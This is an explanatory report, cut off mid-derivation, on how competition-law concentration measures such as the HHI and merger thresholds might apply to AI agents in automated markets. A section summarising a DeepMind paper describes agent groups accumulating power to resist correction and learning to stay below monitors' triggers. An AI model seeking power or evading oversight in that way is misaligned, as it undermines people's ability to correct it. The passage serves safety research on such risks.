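# Could competition-law concentration measures limit dominance by AI agents in automated markets?

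## How do competition authorities measure concentration, and what may they do with the result?

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, limits what firms may do to gain or use power over the markets they sell in. The authorities that enforce it measure concentration, meaning how much of a market a few firms hold, and use the result mainly to decide which mergers to examine closely. These measures date from a time when people set prices. Software now sets many prices, which raises the question of whether measures designed for firms could also limit the influence of individual AI systems.

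An AI agent here means software that uses an AI model to make market decisions, such as pricing, bidding, trading or buying, with little human intervention. An automated market is one in which software makes most of the pricing, bidding or purchasing decisions. In an early case, in April 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two Amazon sellers each asking more than a million dollars for a new copy of a textbook, *The Making of a Fly*. Both sellers used software that followed fixed rules, without any AI. One seller, profnath, kept resetting its price to 0.9983 times that of the other, bordeebook, which kept resetting its own to about 1.27 times profnath's. Every round raised both prices by about a quarter, and bordeebook's reached $23.7 million before anyone stepped in. An AI agent, by contrast, works out its price from data such as rivals' prices, stock and past sales, and may find a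 pricing policy that nobody programmed.

Market power is the ability to profitably hold prices above the competitive level. Neither bookseller had it, because nobody paid their prices. Authorities can rarely observe market power directly, since they would need to know the competitive price, which depends on costs that firms don't disclose. Market shares are much easier to get, and there is reason to expect them to track market power. If a seller with 5 percent of a market raises its price and loses every customer, its rivals need to expand by only about 5 percent to serve them all. If a seller with 80 percent loses just a quarter of its customers, its rivals have to double their output, which they often can't do.

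Market share is only a loose guide to market power. A firm with a large share may have little power if newcomers can enter within weeks, and a firm with a small share may have some power over loyal buyers. Slaughter and May's *New EC Merger Guidelines* (2026) reports that the European Commission's draft merger guidelines, published in April 2026, treat shares as "useful first indicators", which officials weigh together with profit margins, customers' sensitivity to price and barriers to entry. The draft labels shares "low" below 10 percent, "moderate" up to 25, "material" up to 40, "high" up to 50 and "very high" from 50 upwards, according to Greenberg Traurig's *European Commission Publishes Draft Revised Merger Guidelines* (2026).

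### Drawing the boundary of the market

A share means nothing until somebody has decided what it is a share of. Bordeebook may have held half of the supply of new copies of that textbook and a negligible part of the supply of biology books. Authorities usually settle the matter with the hypothetical monopolist test, which goes like this for the textbook:

1. Start with the narrowest plausible group of products, here new printed copies of the book.
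2. Imagine that a single firm controlled every seller of those copies.
3. Ask whether that firm would gain by raising the price slightly, usually by 5 percent, and keeping it there for a year or so.
4. If so many buyers would switch to used copies that the rise would lose money, add used copies to the group and ask again.
5. Stop at the smallest group for which the rise would pay. That group is the market.

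Suppose a copy costs sellers $60, sells for $100, and 1,000 people buy one, for a profit of $40,000. At $105 the margin is $45, so the imagined monopolist must sell at least 889 copies to earn as much. New copies are a market of their own if fewer than about 11 percent of buyers would leave at the higher price. Otherwise, the market is wider. Authorities apply the same test to geography by asking whether buyers would turn to sellers elsewhere. The European Commission sets out its methods in a Market Definition Notice, which it revised in 2024. The notice covers both antitrust and merger cases, according to IEU Monitoring (2024).

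If a monopolist has already raised its price to the most profitable level, any further rise will drive buyers away. A test that starts from that price will therefore define the market too widely and understate the monopolist's share. Economists call this the cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 case in which the US Supreme Court accepted that cellophane competed with other wrapping materials. It matters for automated markets because pricing software may have raised prices before any authority starts measuring.

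### The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index

With the market drawn, the standard summary of its shares is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all participants:

$$\text{HHI} = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_N^2$$

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. It runs from near 0, when very many tiny firms share the market, to 10,000 for a monopoly. Squaring gives big firms much more weight than small ones. If four online sellers share a market, A with 40 percent of sales, B with 36, and C and D with 12 each, the HHI is 1,600 + 1,296 + 144 + 144 = 3,184. C and D together contribute less than a tenth of that. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same figure, here about 3.1.

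Now let C and D merge. Their two squares drop out of the sum and the square of 24 comes in, so the HHI becomes 1,600 + 1,296 + 576 = 3,472, a rise of 288. There is a shortcut. When firms with shares $a$ and $b$ merge, the change is

$$(a+b)^2 - a^2 - b^2 = 2ab$$

and 2 × 12 × 12 is indeed 288. An authority can therefore work out the rise from the merging firms' shares alone, without knowing anything about the rest of the market. The calculation adds up existing shares and contains no forecast of how customers or rivals will react.

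The sum counted C and D separately before the merger because they had separate owners. Authorities normally count firms by owner, whatever software the firms run, but they sometimes look past formal ownership. *A New Playbook For M&A In The EU* (Van Nieuwenborgh, 2026) explains that, according to the Commission's draft, ordinary concentration figures tend to understate a merger's effect when the same investors hold minority stakes in the merging firms and their rivals, and officials may adjust the figures to account for those stakes.

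### The thresholds in force

In the United States, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) share merger review and follow joint guidelines issued in December 2023. They presume a merger between competitors is illegal if it raises the HHI by more than 100 and either leaves the HHI above 1,800 or gives the merged firm a market share above 30 percent. The previous guidelines, from 2010, set the threshold at an HHI above 2,500 with a rise of more than 200 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The 2023 guidelines therefore tightened the test, though Quillian and Nabili point out in *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025) that they returned the threshold to its pre-2010 level.

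According to an analysis on JD Supra, a merger between any two of six or fewer firms of similar size would meet the HHI test. So would a merger between two of seven firms with exactly equal shares, since it would leave an HHI of 1,837. The share test comes from a 1963 Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank*, and can apply to small acquisitions. In JD Supra's example, a firm with a 28 percent share buys one with 2.1 percent, which brings the combined share to 30.1 percent and raises the HHI by about 118.

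These guidelines remained in place after the change of administration in 2025. Vedder Price's *FTC and DOJ Affirm Commitment to Biden-Era Merger Guidelines* reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, rejected calls to scrap them, citing the need for stability, and that the Justice Department followed. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* still treats them as current. They don't bind judges, but the National Law Review reports that some federal courts have cited them as persuasive.

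In December 2026 the European Commission adopted new merger guidelines to replace its 2004 guidelines on mergers between competitors and its 2008 guidelines on other mergers. The new guidelines apply to deals notified from 1 January 2027, according to Business Quarter's *Europe overhauls its corporate merger guidelines* (2026). Until then, the 2004 figures apply. The new figures in the table below come from the April 2026 draft and may have changed after consultation, so anyone assessing an actual deal should use the adopted text.

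The United Kingdom's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asks whether a merger would substantially lessen competition. In its 2021 merger assessment guidelines, it chose not to set any market share or HHI threshold for deciding this. The merger of C and D shows how much the systems differ.

| Rules | Figures | Effect | C and D merge (share 24%, HHI 3,472, rise 288) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US guidelines, 2023 | HHI above 1,800 and rise above 100; or share above 30% and rise above 100 | Agencies presume the merger illegal; the firms may rebut | Agencies presume it illegal |
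| EU guidelines, 2004 | HHI below 1,000; HHI 1,000 to 2,000 and rise below 250; or HHI above 2,000 and rise below 150 | Harm unlikely | Outside every HHI band |
| EU draft, April 2026 | Share below 25%; share below 50% and rise below 150; HHI below 1,000; or HHI 1,000 to 2,000 and rise below 250 | Harm unlikely | Harm unlikely, because the share is below 25% |
| UK guidelines, 2021 | None | Case-by-case judgment | No starting point either way |

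The same merger would therefore start out under suspicion in the United States and be viewed favourably at first in the EU. The 25 percent figure has a precedent in a recital to the EU's merger regulation, which has long treated a combined share of up to 25 percent as a sign that a merger is harmless. The larger difference is that American thresholds identify mergers that raise suspicion, while European ones identify mergers that normally do not. A merger outside the European bands is not presumed harmful. A consultation copy of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the assessment of mergers under Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2026) cites the EU's highest court for the point that the merger regulation contains no presumption in either direction. The Commission has to show that harm is more likely than not. Van Nieuwenborgh stresses that falling within the bands does not guarantee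 approval, particularly where firms compete mainly through innovation.

### Why the HHI has a link to prices

The thresholds are conventions, but the index itself has some theory behind it. In a model that the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838, firms sell an identical product, each decides how much to produce while taking its rivals' output as given, and the price settles where buyers take the total. Let $q_i$ be the output of firm $i$, $Q$ the total output, $P(Q)$ the price and $c_i$ the firm's cost per unit. The firm's profit, $(P(Q) - c_i)\,q_i$, is greatest where

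$$P(Q) + P'(Q)\,q_i - c_i = 0$$

In words, the firm expands until one more unit brings in just enough to cover its cost, after allowing for the slightly lower price on everything else the firm sells. A big firm has more units to lose on, so it holds back more. Write $s_i = q_i/Q$ for the firm's share as a fraction, and $\varepsilon$ for the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 percent. The condition then becomes

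$$\frac{P - c_i}{P} = \frac{s_i}{\varepsilon}$$

The left-hand side is the markup, the part of the price that exceeds cost. Multiplying each firm's markup by its share and adding up gives the market's average:

$$\sum_i s_i\,\frac{P - c_i}{P} = \frac{\sum_i s_i^2}{\varepsilon} = \frac{\text{HHI}}{10{,}000\,\varepsilon}$$

With an elasticity of 2, seller A in the example has a markup of 20 percent, B of 18 percent, and C and D of 6 percent each. The weighted average is 15.9 percent, which equals 3,184 divided by 20,000.

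In Cournot's model, the merged firm cuts its output and its rivals replace some of it, so market shares change after the merger. The post-merger HHI of 3,472 assumes they don't, so the average markup of 17.4 percent that the formula gives for it is wrong. The formula also doesn't show that concentration causes high markups. In this model, A's low costs produce both its large share and its margin. Elasticity matters as much as concentration, so a market with an HHI of 1,800 and an elasticity of 1 has the same average markup as one with an HHI of 3,600 and an elasticity of 2. Economists disagree about how well the HHI predicts harm in practice.

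The derivation assumes that each firm cares only about its own profit, which deserves particular attention where software sets the prices. If sellers take account of how their decisions affect rivals' profits, the average markup will be higher than the HHI implies.

### What the authorities may do

A concentration figure has no legal force by itself, but it serves as evidence when an authority uses one of three powers. It matters most in merger control, under which certain acquisitions must be reviewed and the authority may block them or attach conditions. Whether firms must file depends on separate triggers, such as turnover or the value of the deal. The European Commission (2026) says it can approve a merger unconditionally, accept changes that the firms offer to preserve competition, or prohibit the deal. American agencies have to persuade a judge, and the FTC now brings its merger challenges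 exclusively in federal court, according to Law360's *FTC's Ferguson*. In merger control, the authority acts on a prediction, and nobody needs to have done anything wrong.

Article 102 of the EU's founding treaty bans abuse of dominance, and Section 2 of the US Sherman Act bans monopolisation, the American equivalent. Both concern conduct by a firm that already has great market power. The Brussels Times' *New EU guidelines reshape battlefield for monopolies and fair competition* (2026) lists typical abuses from guidelines that the Commission adopted in September 2026: predatory pricing, margin squeeze (charging rivals so much for an input that they cannot match the dominant firm's own retail price), exclusive dealing and refusal to supply. Market shares help to establish dominance, which EU courts presume at 50 percent unless the circumstances are exceptional, but they don't establish abuse.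 A high share is not in itself unlawful in the EU or the US, so a firm that reaches 90 percent because customers prefer its product has broken no competition law. American courts also allow a lawful monopolist to charge whatever price it likes. Article 102 prohibits unfairly high prices, though the Commission seldom brings such cases.

Bans on agreements between rivals, in Section 1 of the Sherman Act and Article 101 of the EU treaty, hardly depend on concentration. Two small sellers who fix their prices break the law even if ninety others compete with them. An authority needs to prove the agreement. American firms have less official guidance on where cooperation becomes unlawful, because the US agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors at the end of the Biden administration. In February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into a replacement, and Arnold & Porter's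 *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) lists algorithmic pricing among the inquiry's topics.

### Collusion without an agreement

In a cartel, rivals agree on prices or divide up customers, usually in secret, and investigators look for evidence of their meetings and messages. Under tacit collusion, sellers keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing or communicating, and those prices can be as high as a cartel's. Each seller keeps its price high because it expects the others to cut theirs if it cuts its own.

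A simple calculation shows when that expectation is enough. Four identical sellers charge the monopoly price and split a total profit of $M$ each period. A seller that undercuts slightly takes nearly all of $M$ once, after which the others retaliate and nobody earns anything. A seller that holds its price earns $M/4$ every period. If it values a dollar next period at $\delta$ dollars today, the steady stream is worth $(M/4)/(1-\delta)$, which is at least $M$ when $\delta$ is 0.75 or more. For $n$ sellers the condition is

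$$\delta \geq 1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

The $\delta$ required rises from 0.5 with two sellers to 0.95 with twenty, which is one reason authorities worry about coordination in concentrated markets. But $\delta$ also depends on how long a period lasts, which is the time rivals take to notice a price cut and respond. If they take a year and the interest rate is 10 percent, $\delta$ is about 0.91 and the condition fails with more than eleven sellers. If software responds within a day, $\delta$ is above 0.999 and the condition holds with thousands of sellers. The model is crude and leaves out how sellers would settle on a common price without talking, which is presumably much harder for thousands than for four. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that a threshold suited to slow human pricing will fit fast automated pricing.

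The legal powers fit tacit collusion poorly, because it involves no agreement of the usual kind and no single seller need be dominant. Merger control can address it in advance by stopping mergers that would make coordination easier. In assessing that risk, the Commission's draft counts AI and algorithmic pricing among the things that make rivals' behaviour easier to observe, even when the products are complex, according to a summary in the records of the Finnish Parliament (2026). The draft also treats a return to normal competition as enough to deter price-cutting in most cases, so officials need not then find that a seller that cuts its price would face a harsher punishment. Slaughter and May add that, in the draft, rivals' use of a common external provider for automated pricing may itself make coordination easier.

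## How concentrated are markets for AI agents, and who has proposed limits?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84 percent of the world market for AI agents in May 2026, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), an advisory opinion from France's competition authority. The figure covers all uses of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, including drafting emails and writing code, so it is not limited to software that makes market decisions. The Autorité did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

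The 84 percent is enough to put a floor under the HHI, even without knowing how the three firms divide it. If their combined share is $S$, then

$$s_1^2+s_2^2+s_3^2 = \frac{S^2}{3} + \sum_{i=1}^{3}\left(s_i-\frac{S}{3}\right)^2$$

The three firms have a combined share of 84 percent. The sum of their squared shares is smallest when each has 28 percent, which gives 3 × 28² = 2,352 points. Every other firm in the market adds to that, so the HHI is well above the 1,800 that American agencies use in screening mergers.

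The actual split is more lopsided. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution* reports May shares of 46.4 percent for ChatGPT, 27.7 for Gemini and 10.3 for Claude, based on figures from the data firm Sensor Tower. These add up to 84.4 percent, so they are almost certainly the source of the French figure. Their squares sum to 3,026. The remaining 15.6 percent adds almost nothing if many tiny firms share it and 243 points if one firm holds it all, so the HHI is between 3,026 and 3,270, compared with 3,333 for a market of three equal firms.

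### What the 84 percent counts

The Autorité took its 84 percent figure from a news article citing Sensor Tower and did not specify what the figure measures. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) describes the company's market share measure as a share of unique users across mobile apps and the web. So the 84 percent is a share of users, not of visits, time or revenue.

Measured by time spent in assistant apps, the three leaders in the first quarter of 2026 were ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek, which together accounted for nearly 90 percent of the total. The same arithmetic gives a floor of just under 2,700. The market looks highly concentrated on both measures, but Anthropic drops out of the top three when the measure is time spent.

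A count of users weighs a person who asks one question a month the same as a company whose agents work all day. It probably understates Anthropic's share in particular, because Anthropic is best known for a programming tool and its models also run inside other firms' products, such as the search assistant Perplexity and the code editor Cursor. Someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini presumably counts once for each, even though they can move a purchase from one to the other in seconds.

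The market is also hard to define. Most people use these assistants free of charge, and a 5 percent rise on a price of zero is still zero, so the hypothetical monopolist test doesn't work in its usual form. An authority would instead have to ask how many users would leave if the answers got worse or advertising increased. Many might go back to an ordinary search engine. The Autorité excluded the relationship between agents and search engines from its opinion, and including search would presumably raise Google's share a good deal. An HHI of about 3,100 reasonably describes the market for assistants, but it isn't yet evidence of market power.

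### Easy to enter, hard to grow

The figure would be more worrying if newcomers couldn't challenge the three leaders. The Autorité de la concurrence finds that starting an agent business is easier than training a model, because a developer can rent a model from another firm or download one whose weights are public. The developer then depends on its supplier, especially if it rents access.

Growing is harder, mainly because large technology firms can offer their agents to people who already use their other products. Microsoft builds Copilot into its office software, Google builds Gemini into Android, and Meta builds its assistant into WhatsApp. Established firms also learn from their users' questions, and those that own a search engine can find relevant documents more easily. Users who switch to a rival agent can lose the history that made the old one useful.

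Running costs add to the problem because they rise with every use. The Autorité cites an estimate from the consultancy EY that an agent's average multi-step task costs $1.20 in 2026, compared with 4 cents for a single response in 2023. At that price, a popular agent needs a lot of funding, though the figures don't show that AI has become more expensive, because they cover different products. These barriers are high, but the Autorité acknowledges that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the three leaders, reached their present size without controlling the whole supply chain.

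The opinion makes six recommendations:

1. Governments should apply existing law fully, try guidance before new rules, and make any new rules at EU level.
2. Competition authorities should watch large technology firms' stakes in rival agent developers and their partnerships with them, users' practical ability to choose another agent, and the criteria by which agents rank services.
3. Authorities should protect fair access to the channels that distribute agents. The European Commission should consider bringing cloud marketplaces for AI models under the Digital Markets Act, which imposes duties on very large platforms.
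4. Public bodies should help users compare agents, and should test agents themselves.
5. Developers should let agents work with other firms' services and let users take their data to a rival.
6. The technical standards for shopping by agent should be open, and no dominant firm should control them.

None of these caps anyone's market share. The second comes closest to merger control because it draws attention to minority stakes and partnerships, which can tie rivals together without a full takeover.

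### A share of agents is not a share of purchases

A firm can lead the market for agents and still have little effect on the markets in which agents act. The Autorité estimates that agents directly send under 5 percent of the traffic to shopping websites in France, and expects that share could reach nearly 25 percent by 2030. If each assistant sends traffic in proportion to its users, ChatGPT, with 46.4 percent of users, would account for at most 2.3 percent of visits to French online shops today and about 12 percent in 2030. Fully automated purchases weren't available in France when the Autorité published its opinion, so a person still made the decision in most of those visits.

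The effect of a given market share also depends on how differently the agents behave. In May 2026, the Autorité put 350 shopping questions and 200 follow-up questions to ChatGPT and Gemini and recorded which websites they consulted. PPC Land, a trade publication on online marketing, reports that ChatGPT consulted the discussion site Reddit for 87.4 percent of the questions about finding a product, while Gemini consulted its most-visited site, YouTube, for only 19.4 percent. For questions about completing a purchase, Gemini relied heavily on the price-comparison site Idealo and the retailer Cdiscount, far more than ChatGPT did. The Autorité warns that the results are not statistically significant. But if the pattern holds, a shift of users from one assistant to the other would redirect many purchases even if no shop changed its prices.

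### Simulated markets of agents

Since few real markets consist mainly of AI agents, researchers have built artificial ones. In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026) simulated a freelance platform called AI-Work, first described in December 2025. In each round, clients post jobs with budgets, and every agent either bids for jobs or trains to improve a skill. The platform ranks bids by price and by the agent's reputation for that type of work, then assigns the jobs. A capacity setting limits how many jobs one agent may do at once. This limit matters because software, unlike a human freelancer, can run many copies of itself.

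Chiu and colleagues report an experiment in which 100 agents that chose their actions at random competed over 20 runs. When agents could take many jobs at once, those with the best reputations won a disproportionate share of the work because they never had to turn any down. The effect was weaker when the work was more varied. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (equal shares) to nearly 1 (one participant has everything), was 0.70 with one type of job and 0.24 with 64 types.

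A Gini coefficient can't be converted into an HHI. If 30 of the 100 agents shared all the work equally, the Gini would be 0.70 and the HHI only 333. If one agent had 71 percent of the work and the other 99 split the rest equally, the Gini would also be 0.70, but the HHI would be about 5,050. A competition authority would ignore the first market and worry a great deal about the second. The experiment supports the claim that capacity contributes to inequality among agents, but the Gini alone doesn't establish that the market would count as concentrated under competition law.

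The same platform also hosted eight language models and two simple fixed strategies for 100 rounds. The most successful model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, averaged 15.0 percent of the market, and GPT-5 averaged 14.2 percent. Summing the squares of the ten average shares gives an HHI of roughly 1,160, close to the minimum of 1,000 for ten participants. But the platform's rules kept concentration low. It posted 16 jobs per round and let each agent take at most three, so no agent could win more than 18.75 percent of the posted jobs. This limit worked much like a share cap, and the experiment can't show how concentrated the market would have been without it. Chiu and colleagues present AI-Work as a testbed for mechanisms and warn against reading its numbers as forecasts.

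*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) studies agents as buyers, whereas in AI-Work they are sellers. Fifty agents, built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, each had one load of freight to send every day for 30 days, and 20 haulage companies competed to carry the loads. Each agent ranked three carriers from a list showing their prices, ratings and capacities. The platform offered the load to those three in order, moving to the next if a carrier was full. Carriers with more demand than capacity raised their prices, up to a ceiling. For example, if a carrier received requests for three times its capacity, its price rose by 20 percent the next day.

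In the standard version, which used OpenAI's model and showed agents all 20 carriers, the three most popular carriers received on average 79 percent of first choices on day one. Nobody had told the agents to coordinate, and they couldn't see one another's decisions, but they had read similar lists and judged them in similar ways. By the end of the month, the top three's share, weighted towards recent days, had fallen to 42 percent, compared with 18 percent when carriers were picked at random.

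Ezaki and colleagues tested what had broken up the consensus by slowing price adjustments to a fifth of their normal speed. The first-day favourite lost its lead more slowly but ended with much the same share, around 15 to 17 percent. So demand spread because lorries filled up, and prices mostly determined how fast it spread. The correction was expensive for buyers, whose average price per unit rose from 0.53 at the start to 0.96 by the end.

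In some runs the consensus lasted. The final share of the top three ranged from about a third to about two thirds across runs. About three quarters of that variation came from which carriers and loads the simulation drew. Showing agents each carrier's true reliability instead of its customer rating made no detectable difference.

Limiting each AI provider's share of buyers may do little to reduce concentration among the carriers those buyers choose. Ezaki and colleagues compared 50 buyers all using one company's model with 50 buyers divided almost equally among three companies' models (17, 17 and 16). If buyers using the same company's model are counted as one participant, the split lowers the HHI by two thirds, from 10,000 to 3,336. The top three carriers' share fell only from 46 to 41 percent, a difference that could easily be chance, though five runs are too few to rule out a modest benefit.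 The effect was small apparently because models from all three companies tended to favour the same carrier.

Telling agents how much room each carrier had left worked much better, cutting the top three's share to 29 percent and more than doubling the buyers' average gain. The length of the list also mattered. With OpenAI's model, the final share stayed at around 26 to 31 percent when agents saw up to ten carriers and reached 43 percent when they saw all 20. With Google's model, it reached 51 percent when agents saw the full list, while with Anthropic's it stayed between 25 and 31 percent whatever the list's length.

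In both simulations, capacity limits seem to keep a favourite from taking the whole market. That is reassuring for haulage, but much less so for software, data or advice, where the favourite may be able to serve every customer.

### The case that agents make markets more competitive

AI agents could plausibly weaken powerful sellers. People compare few offers because comparing takes time, which lets sellers charge them more. An agent can check hundreds of offers, read the small print and find good but little-known shops. That should help newcomers and push prices down.

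If this is right, the HHI may even move the wrong way. Take the four sellers from the Cournot example, where the elasticity was 2 and the HHI 3,184. At a price of $100, the markups there imply costs of $80 for A, $82 for B and $94 for C and D. Now suppose that buyers' agents also compare alternatives outside the market, and that this doubles the elasticity to 4. With all four still selling, the model gives a price of

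$$P=\frac{80+82+94+94}{4-\tfrac{1}{4}}\approx 93.3$$

which is below C's and D's costs, so they leave. With only A and B remaining, the price settles at 162 ÷ 1.75, or about $92.60. Buyers pay 7 percent less, A has 54 percent of the market and B 46, and the HHI has risen to about 5,040. An authority that looked only at concentration would see a market getting much worse while prices fell. The model has just one price and leaves out quality and variety, so the loss of C and D may hurt some buyers in ways it doesn't register. But it does show that a rising HHI in a market full of agents needn't mean that the agents have harmed anyone.

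The evidence so far is mixed. In the freight simulation, new carriers without ratings got work because agents turned to them when the favourites were full or expensive. One highly reliable carrier started with a poor rating from four early reviews, but it carried 81 loads in the month and finished with a good rating. In AI-Work, agents that could see the previous round's winning prices undercut one another, and winning bids fell from 71 to 61 percent of the client's budget. These agents also tended to spend less time training, so some of the saving may have meant lower quality later.

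The market for assistants has become less lopsided. ChatGPT's share of users fell below 50 percent for the first time in March 2026, and Sensor Tower reports that Claude's share in the United States has more than tripled. The Autorité found that people and companies often use several agents side by side, which makes it harder for any one of them to lock users in. But the largest challenger is Google, an established company, and EMARKETER attributes ChatGPT's decline largely to rivals that can offer AI through products people already use. Established retailers can also build agents. Amazon customers who use its assistant, Rufus, buy at nearly twice the rate of those who don't, although people who already plan to buy something are probably more likely to use it. Agents may well weaken some incumbents while strengthening others that control the interface where the agent appears.

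### Proposals to limit agents' power

The most explicit proposal for a limit comes from AI safety research and is about control much more than prices. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider the possibility that human-level general intelligence will first appear in a network of specialised agents that trade skills, rather than in a single system. They propose confining such agents to a supervised market, partly closed off from the real economy, with safeguards that include "anti-agent-monopoly measures". They worry that a group of agents could outcompete everyone else and use its gains to resist correction.

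The measures would prevent anyone in this market from amassing too much power and computing capacity. They would apply to a single agent, an orchestrator (an agent that assigns work to others), a company that holds agents, or a group of agents acting together. Overseers would flag power-seeking participants for inspection, and the paper's overview also lists a tax on excessive or dangerous accumulation. If one group monopolised resources, separate automatic safeguards could first raise its transaction costs or slow its access and, in extreme cases, pause all non-essential activity.

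Tomašev and colleagues give no numerical thresholds, either for how much power is outsized or for when the tax would start. They think monitors should keep some trigger conditions secret, because agents would otherwise learn to stay just below them. Merger guidelines take nearly the opposite approach, publishing their thresholds so that firms can plan around them.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, suggests giving each user's agent the same starting budget in a virtual currency, so that wealthier users' agents don't outbid the rest for scarce resources. The proposal doesn't limit how far ahead an agent may get after that.

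The simulation studies offer more practical advice. Chiu and colleagues recommend that platforms keep a variety of job types, with a separate reputation for each, and list capacity constraints as a possible remedy. Ezaki and colleagues advise freight platforms to disclose remaining capacity and to keep lists short enough to avoid the steep rise in concentration, which began at about ten carriers in their simulated market. Only their proposal includes a usable number, and it limits how many options a buyer's agent sees rather than any participant's market share.

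A share cap would need to specify both a percentage and what it is a percentage of. Tomašev and colleagues name power and computing capacity, which needn't track sales. An orchestrator might own few computers and earn a 2 percent commission, yet decide which of a hundred other agents gets each job. It would barely affect an HHI based on revenue. Tomašev and colleagues suggest adapting methods that sociologists use to find influential people in social networks, combined with a record of the tools and resources each agent controls. These methods could identify the orchestrator, but they don't produce a market share that an authority could compare with 30 percent.

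## What should count as one participant when software makes the decisions?

An authority must decide who counts as one participant before it can square market shares to calculate the HHI. In a market where ten independently owned sellers hold 10 percent each, six might set prices with software from provider A, three with software from provider B, and one with software it wrote itself. Counting by owner gives ten squares of 100 and an HHI of 1,000, well below the American threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market. Counting all the users of one provider as a single participant gives shares of 60, 30 and 10 percent and an HHI of 4,600.

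The unit can also be narrower or wider. Suppose each seller has two deployments of equal size, one for its own website and one for a marketplace. A deployment is an installation of the software with its own instructions, data and permissions. Each deployment runs five copies at once to keep up with its products. Suppose also that A and B rent the same underlying model from one AI lab.

| Unit | Participants | HHI |
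|---|---|---|
| Running copy | 100 with 1% each | 100 |
| Deployment | 20 with 5% each | 500 |
| Owner | 10 with 10% each | 1,000 |
| Algorithm provider | 60%, 30%, 10% | 4,600 |
| Underlying model | 90%, 10% | 8,200 |

Running copies are a poor unit for counting participants because software starts and stops them as work comes in. A seller that doubled its copies during a sale would halve its contribution to the index even if its sales stayed the same. A record of copies still helps an investigator trace which process placed a particular bid.

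Deployments are more stable. Each one combines instructions, data and limits, so an authority that wants to know how an agent behaves would naturally test a deployment. But when a seller runs two deployments, the same owner keeps the profit from both, can switch either off, and has no reason to let them undercut each other. Counting by owner avoids this problem but leaves out the fact that six of the ten prices come from the same code.

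How much that matters depends on what the provider does. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) describes software that bids on behalf of large batteries in Australia's electricity market. The owner supplies charging limits, warranty terms, contract positions and its risk tolerance. The software forecasts prices and uses these inputs to produce offers for every five-minute interval. The owner remains legally responsible and may override the bids, but Eschenbaum thinks owners rarely do because the calculation is so complex. In this case the provider comes close to making the decision, whereas other providers may only sell a tool whose users choose every setting.

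Counting by underlying model shows that A and B rent the same model even though they look like rivals, which the provider count misses. But it also groups together products that may differ a great deal, because each provider adds its own data, instructions and pricing rules, and plenty of pricing software contains no language model.

### Why the law counts owners

Competition law uses the single-economic-entity doctrine to decide when several companies count as one. In *Copperweld* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, because they share the same interests. In *American Needle* (2010), it held that the 32 teams of the National Football League were not one entity when they licensed their logos through a joint company, because each team was a separately owned business with its own interests.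 EU courts ask whether companies form a single "undertaking", meaning an economic unit, and presume that they do when one wholly owns the other.

Under this doctrine, a seller's copies and deployments count as part of the seller. The six users of A still count as six participants, since each keeps its own profits and can cancel its contract. *American Needle* is a close parallel, because one licensing company made decisions for all the teams and the court still treated the teams as separate businesses.

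Changing the law to treat A's users as one entity would probably backfire. A single entity can't make an agreement with itself, so the change would shield the six sellers from the ban on price-fixing. An authority can avoid the problem by still counting ten sellers for liability and using a different count to measure concentration.

### A figure between ten participants and three

The owner-level HHI fits a market in which no seller cares about its rivals' profits, while the provider-level HHI fits one in which all users of the same software maximise their joint profit. Most real cases presumably lie in between. Economists have already studied a similar problem involving shareholders.

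Large investment funds often own shares in several competing firms, which economists call common ownership. A fund that holds stakes in two airlines gains little when one takes passengers from the other. In 2000, Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop extended an index devised for joint ventures to cover such stakes. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2020), in *Theory and Measurement of Common Ownership*, set out the logic. Managers maximise their own firm's profit plus a weighted sum of rivals' profits. The weight $\kappa_{ij}$ that firm $i$ puts on firm $j$ depends on which investors own both and how much influence they have. In Cournot's model, the average markup then depends on a modified HHI:

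$$\text{MHHI} = \sum_i s_i^2 + \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} \kappa_{ij}\, s_i s_j$$

Researchers have also used the index for ties other than shareholdings. *Unified Merger List in the Container Shipping Industry from 1966 to 2022* (2023) cites work that applied it to shipping consortia and found the industry more concentrated when these alliances were counted.

Applying the formula to shared software requires a different source for the weights. Let the conduct weight $w$ be how much a seller's decisions take account of a rival's profit, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as its own). Assume that $w$ is the same for every pair of sellers with the same provider, and that sellers put no weight on anyone else. Write $G_i$ for the other users of seller $i$'s provider. Seller $i$ chooses its output to maximise

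$$(P - c_i)\,q_i + w \sum_{j \in G_i} (P - c_j)\,q_j$$

Unlike a seller in the original model, this one also minds, to the extent of $w$, that selling one more unit lowers the price its fellow users get. Setting the derivative to zero and rearranging as before gives

$$\frac{P - c_i}{P} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big(s_i + w \sum_{j \in G_i} s_j\Big)$$

Multiplying each markup by the seller's share and adding up leaves two sums on the right, $\sum_i s_i^2$ and $w \sum_i \sum_{j \in G_i} s_i s_j$. With shares in percent, $\sum_i s_i^2$ is the owner-level HHI. The double sum contains every product of two different sellers' shares under the same provider. Those are exactly the terms that appear when the provider's combined share is squared and that are missing when each seller's share is squared separately. So the double sum equals the gap between the provider-level and owner-level figures, and

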